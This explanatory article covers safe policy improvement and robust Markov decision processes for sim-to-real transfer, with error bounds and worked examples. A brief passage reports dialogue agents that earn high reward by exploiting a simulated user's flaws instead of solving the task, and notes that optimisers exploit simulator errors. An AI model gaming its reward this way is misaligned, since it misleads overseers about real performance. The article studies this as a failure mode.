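# Sim-to-real transfer with performance guarantees: safe policy improvement and robust regret in Markov decision processes

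## What does it mean to guarantee a policy's performance before it is deployed?

Sim-to-real transfer means working out a decision rule in a simulator and then using it on the real system. Roboticists do this routinely, because trial and error on the real system would be slow, expensive or dangerous. But no simulator is exact, and a rule that scores well in one can do worse in reality than the rule already in use. A company or hospital faces the same problem when it wants to replace its current rule with one computed from past records. Safe policy improvement, a branch of reinforcement learning (the study of how to learn decision rules from rewards), aims to ensure before the switch that the new rule won't do worse than the old one, or at least to bound the probability that it will.

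Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use the example of an operator who trades electricity with a battery. In each period, the operator sees the battery's charge and the current price, then decides how much energy to buy or sell. Every trade wears the battery down slightly. The operator already has a sensible but crude trading rule that groups ten price levels into three. A finer rule, computed in a simulator with all ten levels, ought to earn more. The battery's physics is well understood, but the operator has to use samples to estimate how prices move. High prices are rare in those samples, so the simulator is least reliable when selling is most profitable.

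### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). The state s contains everything about the present that matters for the future. For the battery, this is its charge, its remaining capacity and the price level. The action a is the amount to buy or sell. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. They depend on nothing earlier than s, which is what "Markov" means. The state must therefore include capacity, because a worn battery and a new one can hold the same charge but behave differently later. The reward r(s, a) is the money made in the period, minus the cost of wear. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t periods away by γᵗ. By a common rule of thumb, the planning horizon is 1/(1−γ) periods, which is about 10,000 for the battery model's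 γ of 0.9999 and about 20 for a γ of 0.95.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy draws its action from a probability distribution π(a | s). In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) points out that randomised policies are awkward to explain to practitioners. A doctor, for example, may not want to choose a treatment at random. He also proves that when the transition probabilities are known, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

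The return of policy π under transition probabilities P is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

ρ(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The sum inside the brackets is random because prices may rise or fall, and the return is its mean. If every reward is at most R_max in absolute value, the return is at most R_max/(1−γ) in absolute value.

A policy's state occupancy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state. For state s, this is the sum over all t of γᵗ times the probability of being in s at time t. Petrik and colleagues multiply the result by (1−γ) so that the occupancies sum to one, while Grand-Clément leaves them unscaled and counts state-action pairs instead of states. Either way, the return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, so states that the policy rarely visits contribute little.

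An example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how a change that improves a policy in the simulator can make it worse on the real system. From a starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state with probability 1−p; action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. A policy that reaches the good state with probability q each time has return γq/(1−γ²), which is about 4.74q when γ = 0.9. Suppose the true p is 0.45, the simulator uses 0.55, and the current policy always takes action 2. In the simulator, switching to action 1 raises the return from 2.13 to 2.61. On the real system, the same switch lowers it from 2.61 to 2.13. An error of 0.1 in one probability turns a predicted gain into an equally large loss, and solving the simulator more precisely would not help.

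### Where the estimated model comes from

The operator never sees the true transition probabilities, P*, and has to work with an estimate, P̂. One way to get P̂ is to write a simulator from engineering knowledge, such as a robot's equations of motion or a battery's charging curve. The simulator's errors are systematic. If the friction term is wrong, running the program more times will neither correct it nor reveal the mistake. Any bound on this error has to come from measurements on the real system or from expert judgement about how far off the equations could be.

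The other way is to fit a model to logged data by counting. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the usual estimate: the number of times that s′ followed action a in state s, divided by the number of times that the log contains a in s. The main error is sampling error, which shrinks as the count grows and which statistical theory can bound without knowledge of the system. This error varies widely between actions because the old policy generated the log. Actions that policy seldom took have few records, and actions it never took have none. Engelen and colleagues disable the unrecorded actions in the fitted model. Counting also assumes that the recorded state captures everything relevant and that the system has not changed since. If either assumption is false, a longer log does not correct the resulting error.

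Many real models combine known structure with estimates from data. In the battery problem, physics determines the charge and the wear, so only the transitions between ten price levels have to be estimated. A model fitted entirely to data would have to cover 1,000 state-action pairs. Engelen and colleagues use similar knowledge when the same component can fail with the same probability in many configurations, pooling the records from all of them. They report that using this structure and pruning actions that cannot be optimal reduces the data requirement by orders of magnitude. The saving depends on the assumed dependence being real, so the approach reduces sampling error but risks systematic error.

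However P̂ is obtained, methods for safe policy improvement need some measure of how wrong it can be. Most use an error function, which bounds the distance between P̂ and P* for each state and action, and an uncertainty set, which contains every model within that bound.

### Safe compared with what?

The baseline policy π_B is the policy now running on the real system. It may be a rule that experts wrote, last year's software, or a policy that engineers trained earlier in a cruder simulator. A new policy π is safe in the exact sense if

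ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*)

that is, if its true return is at least the baseline's. Both sides use the true model, so nobody can check the inequality directly before deployment.

Performance loss instead compares a policy with the optimal one. If π* is the optimal policy for the true model, the loss of π is ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π, P*). A bound on this loss does not by itself make a policy safe. Suppose the optimal return is 100 and the baseline earns 95. A proof that the new policy loses at most 20 against the optimum guarantees a return of at least 80, so the new policy could still be much worse than the baseline. Petrik and colleagues find this gap in the most obvious approach, deploying the policy that is optimal in the simulator. They can bound its loss in terms of the simulator's error, but they cannot show that it is safe. Conversely, the baseline is safe by definition but may be far from optimal,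 so the difficulty lies in improving on it while guaranteeing safety.

When the model comes from limited data, exact safety is usually too much to promise for any policy other than the baseline. The usual guarantee has two tolerances:

Pr[ ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy performs at most ζ worse than the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) stress in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ζ is slack, so a policy can satisfy the condition without improving on the baseline. Petrik and colleagues use ζ with the opposite sign, for an improvement guaranteed under every model in the uncertainty set.

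The size of ζ matters as much as that of δ. ζ has the same units as the return, which for the battery is money. Every return lies between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ), so every policy meets the guarantee once ζ reaches 2R_max/(1−γ). With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, this threshold is 40. Engelen and colleagues observe that people often fix δ and a minimum number of records, then compute ζ. A guarantee with 95% confidence may then have a ζ too large to be useful.

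### What the probability ranges over

A guarantee that holds "with probability 95%" can treat one of two things as random. In a frequentist guarantee, the true model is fixed and the data are random. If we collected the log many times from the same system and ran the same algorithm on each log, at most a fraction δ of the runs would end with a policy more than ζ worse than the baseline. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests such a guarantee, for choices between two options, by running these repetitions on synthetic data. Its algorithm abstains where uncertainty is high and leaves the decision to the baseline. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the rate of false improvements stayed at or below 0.05.

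A Bayesian guarantee treats the logged data as fixed and the model as random. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over possible models, updates it on the data, and looks for a policy that is at most ζ worse than the baseline on a set of models with total posterior probability of at least 1−δ. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from this definition.

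The frequentist guarantee describes how the procedure performs across many hypothetical price histories, but the battery operator cannot tell whether the history at hand is one of the misleading ones. The Bayesian guarantee is about this particular history, but it is only as good as the prior. Papers are not always clear about which guarantee they offer. Laroche and colleagues describe their bounds as Bayesian, yet the ζ in their main theorem has the same form, a logarithm divided by a count, as the bound of Petrik and colleagues, which is frequentist because it treats the samples as random and the true model as fixed. If an engineer simply asserts that the simulator is accurate to within some margin, the guarantee involves neither kind of probability and is conditional on the engineer being right.

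### Cost limits and forbidden states

"Safe" has other meanings in reinforcement learning, and a policy that meets one of them can fail the others. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the common alternatives, which constrain something other than the reward, such as a cost c(s, a) or visits to unsafe states.

| Requirement | Condition | What it still allows |
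|---|---|---|
| Not worse than the baseline | ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*) | Any damage that enough reward elsewhere offsets |
| Limit on expected cost | E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ | High cost in some runs, if others are cheap |
| Limit on the chance of entering an unsafe state | Pr[s_t unsafe at some t] ≤ ξ | Entry in a fraction ξ of runs, for any length of time |
| Limit at every step, with certainty | Pr[c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ] = 1 for all t | No violation, but perhaps no useful policy either |

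The conditions in the middle of the table are easy to confuse. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state, without discounting. A robot that spends 50 steps in an unsafe state in 1% of its runs has an expected cost of 0.5, and so does a robot that spends a single step in one in 50% of its runs. Any limit on expected cost accepts both robots or rejects both, although their chances of an unsafe visit are 1% and 50%. The expected number of unsafe steps is at least the probability of an unsafe visit, so a tight enough cost limit implies the probability limit, but it also rejects some policies that meet the probability limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction for robots trained in simulation and extend an earlier training method to handle a limit on the probability of collision directly. They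 ran the resulting policies on a humanoid and a small drone, but acknowledge that the hardware version did not meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

Limits that must hold at every step are harder still. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a maximum drug dose. No later good result can excuse exceeding it. The survey notes that an ordinary MDP can encode such a limit by sending every violation to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. If the penalty is finite, however, a policy may still risk a small chance of failure for a large enough reward.

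A guarantee against the baseline provides none of this protection unless the baseline already had it, and even then the new policy may earn its return in a more dangerous way. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a shield, which removes risky actions before the improvement starts. From the logs and a user-supplied list of unsafe states, they compute the highest plausible probability that an action leads to an unsafe state before the goal, assuming the most careful behaviour afterwards. The shield removes actions for which this probability exceeds a threshold θ, set to 0.2 in three small test problems and 0.01 in a larger maze. Because the calculation starts afresh in each state, the risk over a whole run can add up to more than θ. On a grid with holes in the ice, and with little data, the unshielded methods produced policies that took unsafe actions, while the shielded ones almost never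 had a negative return. This is indirect evidence of safety, because every unsafe state in these tests carries a negative reward, so a negative return shows that a policy risks reaching one, but a policy can run that risk and still have a positive return.

### Why a good average allows a bad run

Suppose the operator's old rule earns 100 every month. A new rule earns 130 in nine months out of ten and loses 100 in the tenth. Its mean is 107, so it is safe in the exact sense, with ζ and δ both at zero, but it will still lose money about once a year. The confidence level does not affect this, because δ is the chance of picking a bad policy, not the share of bad months under a good one.

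The return averages over starting states as well as chance within a run, so a new policy can be better overall and still do worse whenever the battery starts out empty. The return also discounts later losses. At γ = 0.95, a loss 100 periods away counts for about 0.6% of its undiscounted value, compared with 99% at the battery model's γ of 0.9999. A failure that reliably happens late may therefore barely affect the comparison.

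Published worst-case figures need the same care. Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiment 100,000 times and reported the average over the worst 1% of runs. Each run consisted of drawing a dataset and training a policy on it, and was scored by that policy's expected return. The figure therefore reflects the effect of an unlucky dataset, but not of an unlucky month under a policy already in use. An operator who could not survive such a month needs a separate limit, for instance on the variance of the return or the probability of a large loss.

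## How do errors in the estimated transitions turn into lost return?

The battery operator has an estimate of how prices move and wants to know how much money errors in that estimate could cost. The operator first bounds the distance between each estimated distribution and the true one. The operator then follows the error through time, because an error in forecasting the next state carries into every forecast that starts from that state.

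### The error of a single estimate

The usual measure of the error is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states:

‖P*(· | s, a) − P̂(· | s, a)‖₁ = Σ_s′ |P*(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|

In the two-action example above, the simulator gave the good state a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.45 and the bad state 0.45 instead of 0.55, so the L1 distance was 0.2. Half of that, 0.1, is the probability that the simulator put on the good state but should have put on the bad one. The largest possible distance is 2, when the two distributions have no next state in common.

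The error function e(s, a) is any upper bound on this distance. When the model comes from counted data, Petrik and colleagues derive it from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For N independent samples from a distribution over |S| next states,

Pr[ ‖P* − P̂‖₁ ≥ ε ] ≤ (2^|S| − 2) exp(−Nε²/2)

This bound comes from bounding the error for each set of next states separately. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any such set. By Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sample averages), the chance of overestimating one set's probability by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−Nε²/2). There are 2^|S| sets, and two of them, the empty set and the full set, have no error. Adding up the chances for the other 2^|S| − 2 sets gives the bound.

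The bound has to hold for every state and action at once, so Petrik and colleagues allow each pair a failure probability of δ/(|S||A|), where |A| is the number of actions. Solving for ε, with 2^|S| − 2 rounded up to 2^|S|, gives

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the log contains action a in state s, and the logarithm is natural. The factor |S||A| comes from covering every state-action pair, 2^|S| from covering every event, and 1/δ from the required confidence.

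With 25 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 visits to a pair, e is about 0.71, so the model may have put up to 35% of the probability on the wrong next states. The events contribute 17.3 of the logarithm's 24.9, the pairs 4.6 and the confidence level only 3.0. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore increases e only to 0.76, whereas halving e takes four times as many visits. At 12 visits or fewer, the formula gives a value above 2, which places no restriction on the transitions.

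Known structure reduces e by shrinking the logarithm. In the battery problem, only the price transitions are uncertain, so the formula has to cover ten distributions over ten outcomes. With 100 observations of each price level, e is about 0.49. This calculation assumes that each count was fixed in advance. In a real log, the count depends on where earlier transitions led, so a rigorous bound must hold for every possible count. This adds a term to the logarithm that grows with the log of the number of records.

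### The set of models that the data allow

The estimate and its error function together define the uncertainty set:

Ξ = { ξ : ‖ξ(· | s, a) − P̂(· | s, a)‖₁ ≤ e(s, a) for every s and a }

Each ξ is a complete transition model. If the sampling assumptions hold, Ξ contains the true model with probability at least 1−δ over repeated logs.

This set is (s, a)-rectangular, which means that the distribution for each state-action pair can be chosen independently of the others. A worst-case model can therefore combine the worst distribution for every pair. In an s-rectangular set, the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but different states remain independent. Grand-Clément shows that both assumptions allow robust policies to be computed efficiently, which is the main reason for accepting them.

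However, a rectangular set may contain models that cannot exist. In the earlier example, action 1 reaches the good state with probability p and action 2 reaches it with probability 1−p. If the estimate of p is 0.5 and e is 0.1 for both actions, the (s, a)-rectangular set includes a model in which both actions reach the good state with probability 0.45, although the two probabilities must sum to one. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, so its return is 2.37, but its worst-case return over the rectangular set is 2.13.

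An s-rectangular set can remove the impossible model here because both actions belong to the same state, but it cannot express a link between states. Electricity prices, for example, follow the same process whether the battery is full or empty. A set that treats every combination of charge and price separately includes models in which prices tend to fall when the battery is full and rise when it is empty. Guarding against such models makes the operator more cautious than the data require.

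### Credible sets and the percentile criterion

The set Ξ is a confidence set, so it gives a frequentist guarantee. Its Bayesian counterpart, a credible set, contains the true model with a chosen posterior probability. In *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), Petrik and Russel build uncertainty sets from credible sets and then make them smaller. They point out that a set can give a valid lower bound on the return without containing the true model, as long as its worst-case return lies below the true return with the required probability.

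Delage and Mannor take a more direct route in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). Their percentile criterion looks for the policy π with the highest value of y such that

Pr[ ρ(π, P) ≥ y | data ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the posterior distribution of P. With δ = 0.05, y is the 5th percentile of the policy's return across plausible models.

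The three approaches give different results for the same data. Suppose action 1 in the example has 100 records, 50 of which ended in the good state, and the transitions of other actions don't matter. The estimated return from always taking action 1 is 2.37. The figures below use δ = 0.05 and, for the Bayesian rows, a uniform prior on p.

| Approach | Lowest p it allows for | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
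| L1 confidence set | 0.35 | 1.67 |
| Symmetric 95% credible set | 0.40 | 1.91 |
| 5th percentile of the return | 0.42 | 1.98 |

The confidence set is the widest mainly because it uses a general inequality that overstates how often a sample average is far from the true value. Rounding 2^|S| − 2 up to 2^|S| widens it a little further. The credible set is narrower because it uses the actual shape of the posterior. The percentile criterion is slightly less conservative still because it ignores errors that would only raise the return.

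Both gains have drawbacks. The Bayesian rows depend on the prior, which here counts as much as two extra records. For an action with no records, the credible set depends only on the prior, while the confidence set correctly allows every distribution. The percentile criterion is also harder to optimise, because each model drawn from the posterior must apply to the whole problem. An algorithm therefore can't find the worst case separately in each state, as it can with a rectangular set.

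### Errors that visit counts cannot reveal

All three approaches measure only sampling error. A large N(s, a) can make a systematic error look impossible.

A missing state variable can also make the true error larger than e. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time in summer and 50% in winter, but the log does not record the season. The old policy took the action 10,000 times, 9,000 of them in summer, so the estimated success rate is 86%. A new policy that takes the action equally often in both seasons will succeed 70% of the time. The true L1 error is 0.32, but with 25 states and 4 actions the formula gives an e of 0.07.

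A simulator can also have the wrong structure. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, studied dialogue agents that train by talking to a language model that simulates the user. They found that the simulated user often accepts wrong answers or gives away the correct answer too early. An agent can then earn a high reward by exploiting this behavior instead of solving the task.

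The error may also lie outside the transition table. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) transferred a driving policy from the CARLA simulator to a full-size van. The original policy saw a complete overhead map of the scene, but the van had only a front camera, so software had to reconstruct a partial map from its images. The same steering command also turned the simulated car and the van by different amounts. Before the road tests, the team tested three policies in CARLA with the new inputs and controls. Even after retraining, the policies travelled only 44% to 69% as far as their original versions. This drop could not have been predicted by counting visits to each simulated state.

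Even a correct model goes out of date when the system changes after the data were collected, a problem called drift. Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, trains a controller to manage how much context, prompting and tool use a language-model agent uses. The analysis assumes that the agent's response to the controller is stable. Wang notes that a model update, a new prompt template or a changed tool interface can break that assumption.

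An engineer can add a margin to e for errors of this kind, or test the policy against fresh data from the real system. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses the second approach, and its safety guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy.

### How one-step errors accumulate

Suppose, then, that e is valid. To see what it implies for the return, fix a policy π and compare two models, P₁ and P₂. Let v₁(s) and v₂(s) be the policy's values, meaning its returns when it starts from state s, under each model. Once π is fixed, a model reduces to a table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Treating that table as a matrix, the values satisfy

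v₁ = r + γP₁v₁ and v₂ = r + γP₂v₂

because a state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy goes next. Subtract the second equation from the first, then add and subtract γP₁v₂:

v₁ − v₂ = γP₁(v₁ − v₂) + γ(P₁ − P₂)v₂

The last term is the damage from one wrong transition, valued as if the rest of the run followed P₂. The first term on the right carries forward the damage from later transitions. Solving for the difference gives

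v₁ − v₂ = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ γ(P₁ − P₂)v₂

The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so it adds up the discounted visits to each state under P₁. The difference in return is exactly the damage from one wrong transition in each state, multiplied by the policy's discounted visits to that state and summed over all states.

The bound comes from limiting the damage at each visit. No value exceeds R_max/(1−γ) in absolute terms, so an L1 error of e(s) changes the expected next value by at most e(s)R_max/(1−γ). The discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ). Writing u(s) for the policy's occupancy under P₁, scaled to sum to one, gives the consequence of Lemma 10 in Petrik and colleagues' paper:

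|ρ(π, P₁) − ρ(π, P₂)| ≤ γR_max/(1−γ)² · Σ_s u(s) e(s)

One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because a single wrong transition can affect all future rewards, and the other because the policy can encounter a wrong transition at every step. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and an error of 0.1 everywhere, one wrong transition reduces the return by at most 1.9. The discounted number of steps is 1/(1−γ) = 20, so the total loss is at most 38.

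Lemma 11 compares the true model with any other model ξ in the uncertainty set. Both are within e of P̂, but possibly on opposite sides, so they can be as much as 2e apart. The bound on the difference in return therefore doubles.

### What can the simulator's optimal policy lose?

The simplest plan is to find the policy π_sim that is optimal under P̂ and deploy it. Its loss against the truly optimal policy π* is the sum of three differences:

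ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_sim, P*) = [ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π*, P̂)] + [ρ(π*, P̂) − ρ(π_sim, P̂)] + [ρ(π_sim, P̂) − ρ(π_sim, P*)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy beats π_sim in the simulator. Each outer bracket compares one policy under P* and P̂, so Lemma 10 bounds it. Replacing e by its largest value, ‖e‖∞, yields Petrik and colleagues' Theorem 8:

ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_sim, P*) ≤ 2γR_max/(1−γ)² · ‖e‖∞

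The 2 in this formula comes from the two policies. It is not the 2 from Lemma 11, because one of the two models here is always P̂, the centre of the set.

For γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and a largest error of 0.1, the bound is 76. Returns in this problem lie between −20 and 20, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 40, and the bound is correct but uninformative. It becomes informative only when the largest error is below (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.053 here and about 0.0001 at the battery model's γ of 0.9999.

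Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the bound can exceed the largest possible loss. The standard derivation adds newly misplaced probability at every step, regardless of how much is still correctly placed. With an error of 0.1 per step, it bounds the L1 distance between the predicted and true state distributions by 2 after 20 steps and by 4 after 40, although this distance can never exceed 2.

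They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. An L1 error of ε moves at most a fraction ε/2 of the remaining overlap at each step, so at least (1−ε/2)ᵗ is left after t steps. With ε = 0.1, at least 36% of the probability is still in the right place after 20 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, summing over time bounds the difference between one policy's values under the two models by

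1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2))

Rewards between −1 and 1 have twice the range, which doubles this figure. Lobel and Parr double it again for the loss of the simulator's optimal policy, using the same split as above. At γ = 0.95 the results are as follows.

| Largest L1 error | Loss bound from Theorem 8 | Loss bound from Lobel and Parr | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 40 |
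| 0.05 | 38 | 26 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 76 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.71 | 540 | 70 | 40 |

The two bounds nearly agree for small errors. At an error of 0.1, the tighter bound is barely below the largest possible loss. At 0.71, the error from 100 visits in the earlier case, both bounds are useless.

Lobel and Parr prove that the bound for a single policy is tight. In their example, an agent stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 at each step. The simulator wrongly gives the agent a 5% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The first state's true value is 20 and its simulated value is 10.3, and this difference is exactly the maximum their formula allows. They do not show that the doubled bound on the loss is equally tight. Still, any substantial improvement needs to use more information than the largest error.

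### Weighting errors by where the policy goes

Theorem 8 charges every state for the worst error anywhere, even if neither policy goes near it. The step before the last in its proof is more precise:

loss ≤ γR_max/(1−γ)² · [ Σ_s u_π*(s) e_π*(s) + Σ_s u_π_sim(s) e_π_sim(s) ]

Here e_π(s) is the error for the action that π takes in s, averaged over actions if π is randomised. Suppose the error is 0.1 in states with rare, high prices and 0.01 elsewhere, and both policies have 5% of their occupancy in the high-price states. The average error is then 0.0145 for each policy, and the bound falls from 76 to 11.

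This average must use the new policy's occupancy, not the baseline's. If the simulator exaggerates the profit from high prices, π_sim may spend half its time in those states, which raises its average error to 0.055 and the bound to 26. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) present this as the central problem in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A model can predict 99% of transitions correctly but fail on one that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. An optimiser is good at finding such transitions because an error that raises the simulated return looks like a source of reward.

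The operator can't calculate either occupancy in the formula because both belong to the true model. Lemma 10 also holds with the models swapped, which replaces them with occupancies in the simulator. The average error for π_sim is then easy to compute. The optimal policy π* remains unknown, but its average error is at most the largest that any policy could have in the simulator. Finding that maximum is an ordinary planning problem with e(s, a) as the reward. Dann and colleagues prove a related result for learned simulators. Searching for the policy with the most misleading simulated value is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem that rewards one-step error. Their algorithm collects real data where this search finds large errors and refits the simulator. In their control experiments, it reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most to policies.

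The bound also overstates the lost return when the model's errors shift probability between states of similar value, because such a shift changes the return only if the values differ. The bound allows for values anywhere from −20 to 20. If every state's value under the policy lies between 9 and 11, an error of 0.1 changes the return by at most 0.095 per step instead of 1.9, and the bound for one policy falls from 38 to 1.9. Dann and colleagues give the extreme example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static gets almost every observation wrong but still gives every policy its correct value.

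The benefit of combining these refinements is limited because the exact identity takes the occupancy from one model and the values from the other. If an operator takes either one from the simulator, the other must come from the real system, where it is unknown. Assuming the worst case for the unknown quantity is safe, but it loses part of the benefit.

### Two transfer bounds from 2026

Recent transfer theorems have the same structure, with different measures of error. For their dialogue agents, Wang and colleagues consider a conversation of H turns without discounting and a single fixed policy π. They define δᵢ as the expected L1 error of the simulated user at turn i, averaged over real conversations that the policy would have. If every reward is at most R_max in absolute value, the difference between real and simulated return is at most

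R_max · Σ_i (H − i) δᵢ

for i from 0 to H−1. An error on the first turn has a weight of H and an error on the last has a weight of 1, because an early mistake changes everything that follows. With 20 turns, rewards between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.1 on every turn, the bound is 21, when the largest possible difference is 40. That is informative for one policy. Choosing the best policy in the simulator involves two such comparisons, however, and raises the figure to 42.

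The averages δᵢ make the theorem tighter than one that uses the largest error, but they are harder to obtain. Measuring them directly would require real people to talk to the new agent, which the simulator was supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues instead try to reduce the error by training the simulated user on human conversations. This improved their agents' results, but the improvement does not determine the value of δᵢ.

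For the van, Huang and colleagues bound the loss in return by three terms. They assume limits on the errors in labelling the camera image, on the errors in following the commanded speed and curvature, and on the total variation distance (half the L1 distance) between the observations in the last phase of training and those on the road. If δ is the last of these limits, its term is 2R_maxδ/(1−γ)², which has the same squared factor as the older lemmas. The team trained with γ = 0.98, which makes the term 5,000 R_maxδ. Two returns can differ by at most 100 R_max, so the bound can be informative only if δ is below 0.02, even before adding the other two terms.

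The van nevertheless followed other cars, avoided obstacles and stopped at stop signs without any training on real roads, although a safety layer capped its speed at 15 km/h in early tests. When a bound exceeds the largest possible loss, transfer may still succeed, but the bound does not guarantee it.

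## What does planning for the worst plausible model guarantee?

In the bounds so far, the operator solved the simulator first and worked out the possible damage afterwards. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) takes the error into account during planning. The operator looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst model in the uncertainty set Ξ:

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π, ξ)

Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The operator commits to a policy, and nature then picks the transition model in Ξ that gives this policy its lowest return. If the policy is randomised, nature knows the action probabilities but not the action the operator will draw. The return a policy earns against nature is therefore the least it can earn under any model in Ξ.

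### The robust Bellman equation

Planners solve an ordinary MDP with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. In 2005, Iyengar and, in a separate paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave efficient methods for a robust version, which adds nature's choice. For an (s, a)-rectangular set it is

v(s) = max_a min_{p∈Ξ(s,a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) v(s′) ]

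where Ξ(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that the set allows for action a in state s. To solve the equation, the operator starts with any guess for v and applies the right-hand side to every state, over and over. Each pass shrinks the largest error in v by a factor of at least γ. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, about 150 passes reduce the error from 20 to 0.01. The maximising actions then form a robust policy, and v gives its worst-case return from each state. This policy is deterministic.

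Later work, including a 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, extended the equation to s-rectangular sets. The operator chooses action probabilities, and nature then chooses the distributions for all the actions in the state together. The best robust policy may have to be randomised. In the earlier two-action example, with p between 0.45 and 0.55, either action alone guarantees a return of 2.13, while tossing a coin between them guarantees 2.37.

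### What rectangularity costs

When the real uncertainty links the states, a rectangular set contains impossible models, and the robust Bellman equation plans for those too.

Suppose the battery is full and empty in alternate periods, starting full. The operator earns 1 in a full period if the price rises and 1 in an empty period if it falls. The probability of a rise is the same in every period and lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A higher probability raises expected earnings in full periods and lowers them in empty ones, so with γ = 0.95 the expected return stays between 9.95 and 10.05. But the robust Bellman equation uses the worst probability for each state, which is 0.4 when the battery is full and 0.6 when it is empty. The expected reward is then 0.4 in every period, and the value is 8. This is 2 below the expected return of 10 at a probability of 0.5, although the true expected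 return can be only 0.05 below it.

The figure of 8 is still a valid lower bound because it is the worst case over a larger set. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, describe this set as the s-rectangular hull, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original models. Anyone who applies the equation to linked states is in effect planning for the hull.

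Avoiding the hull is hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that without rectangularity, even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. The best policy may also need to remember the whole history. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and colleagues that (s, a)- and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which this state-by-state method works with arbitrary rewards. Researchers have proposed sets that link states in particular ways, such as through a few shared factors, but these sets need special methods.

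How much the extra pessimism matters depends on the application. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. Real wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, but in the model, nature chooses the wind in response to that policy. The model is a poor fit for a steady wind of unknown strength and a better fit for gusts that change from place to place.

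### Nature's move in a single state

For an L1 set, the inner minimisation can be done by hand. Suppose an action has three possible next states with estimated probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and values (10, 4, 0), and that e = 0.2. The expected value under the estimated probabilities is 6.2. At most e/2 = 0.1 of the probability can move, since the L1 distance counts each move twice. The worst case moves it from the best state to the worst, which gives probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and an expected value of 5.2.

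With a larger e, nature empties the best state, then starts on the next best:

| Error bound e | Probability moved | Worst distribution | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 5.2 |
| 0.71 | 0.355 | (0.145, 0.3, 0.555) | 2.65 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

For an action with 100 visits in a problem with 25 states, the bound e was 0.71. At that level, the worst plausible model lowers the expected value by more than half.

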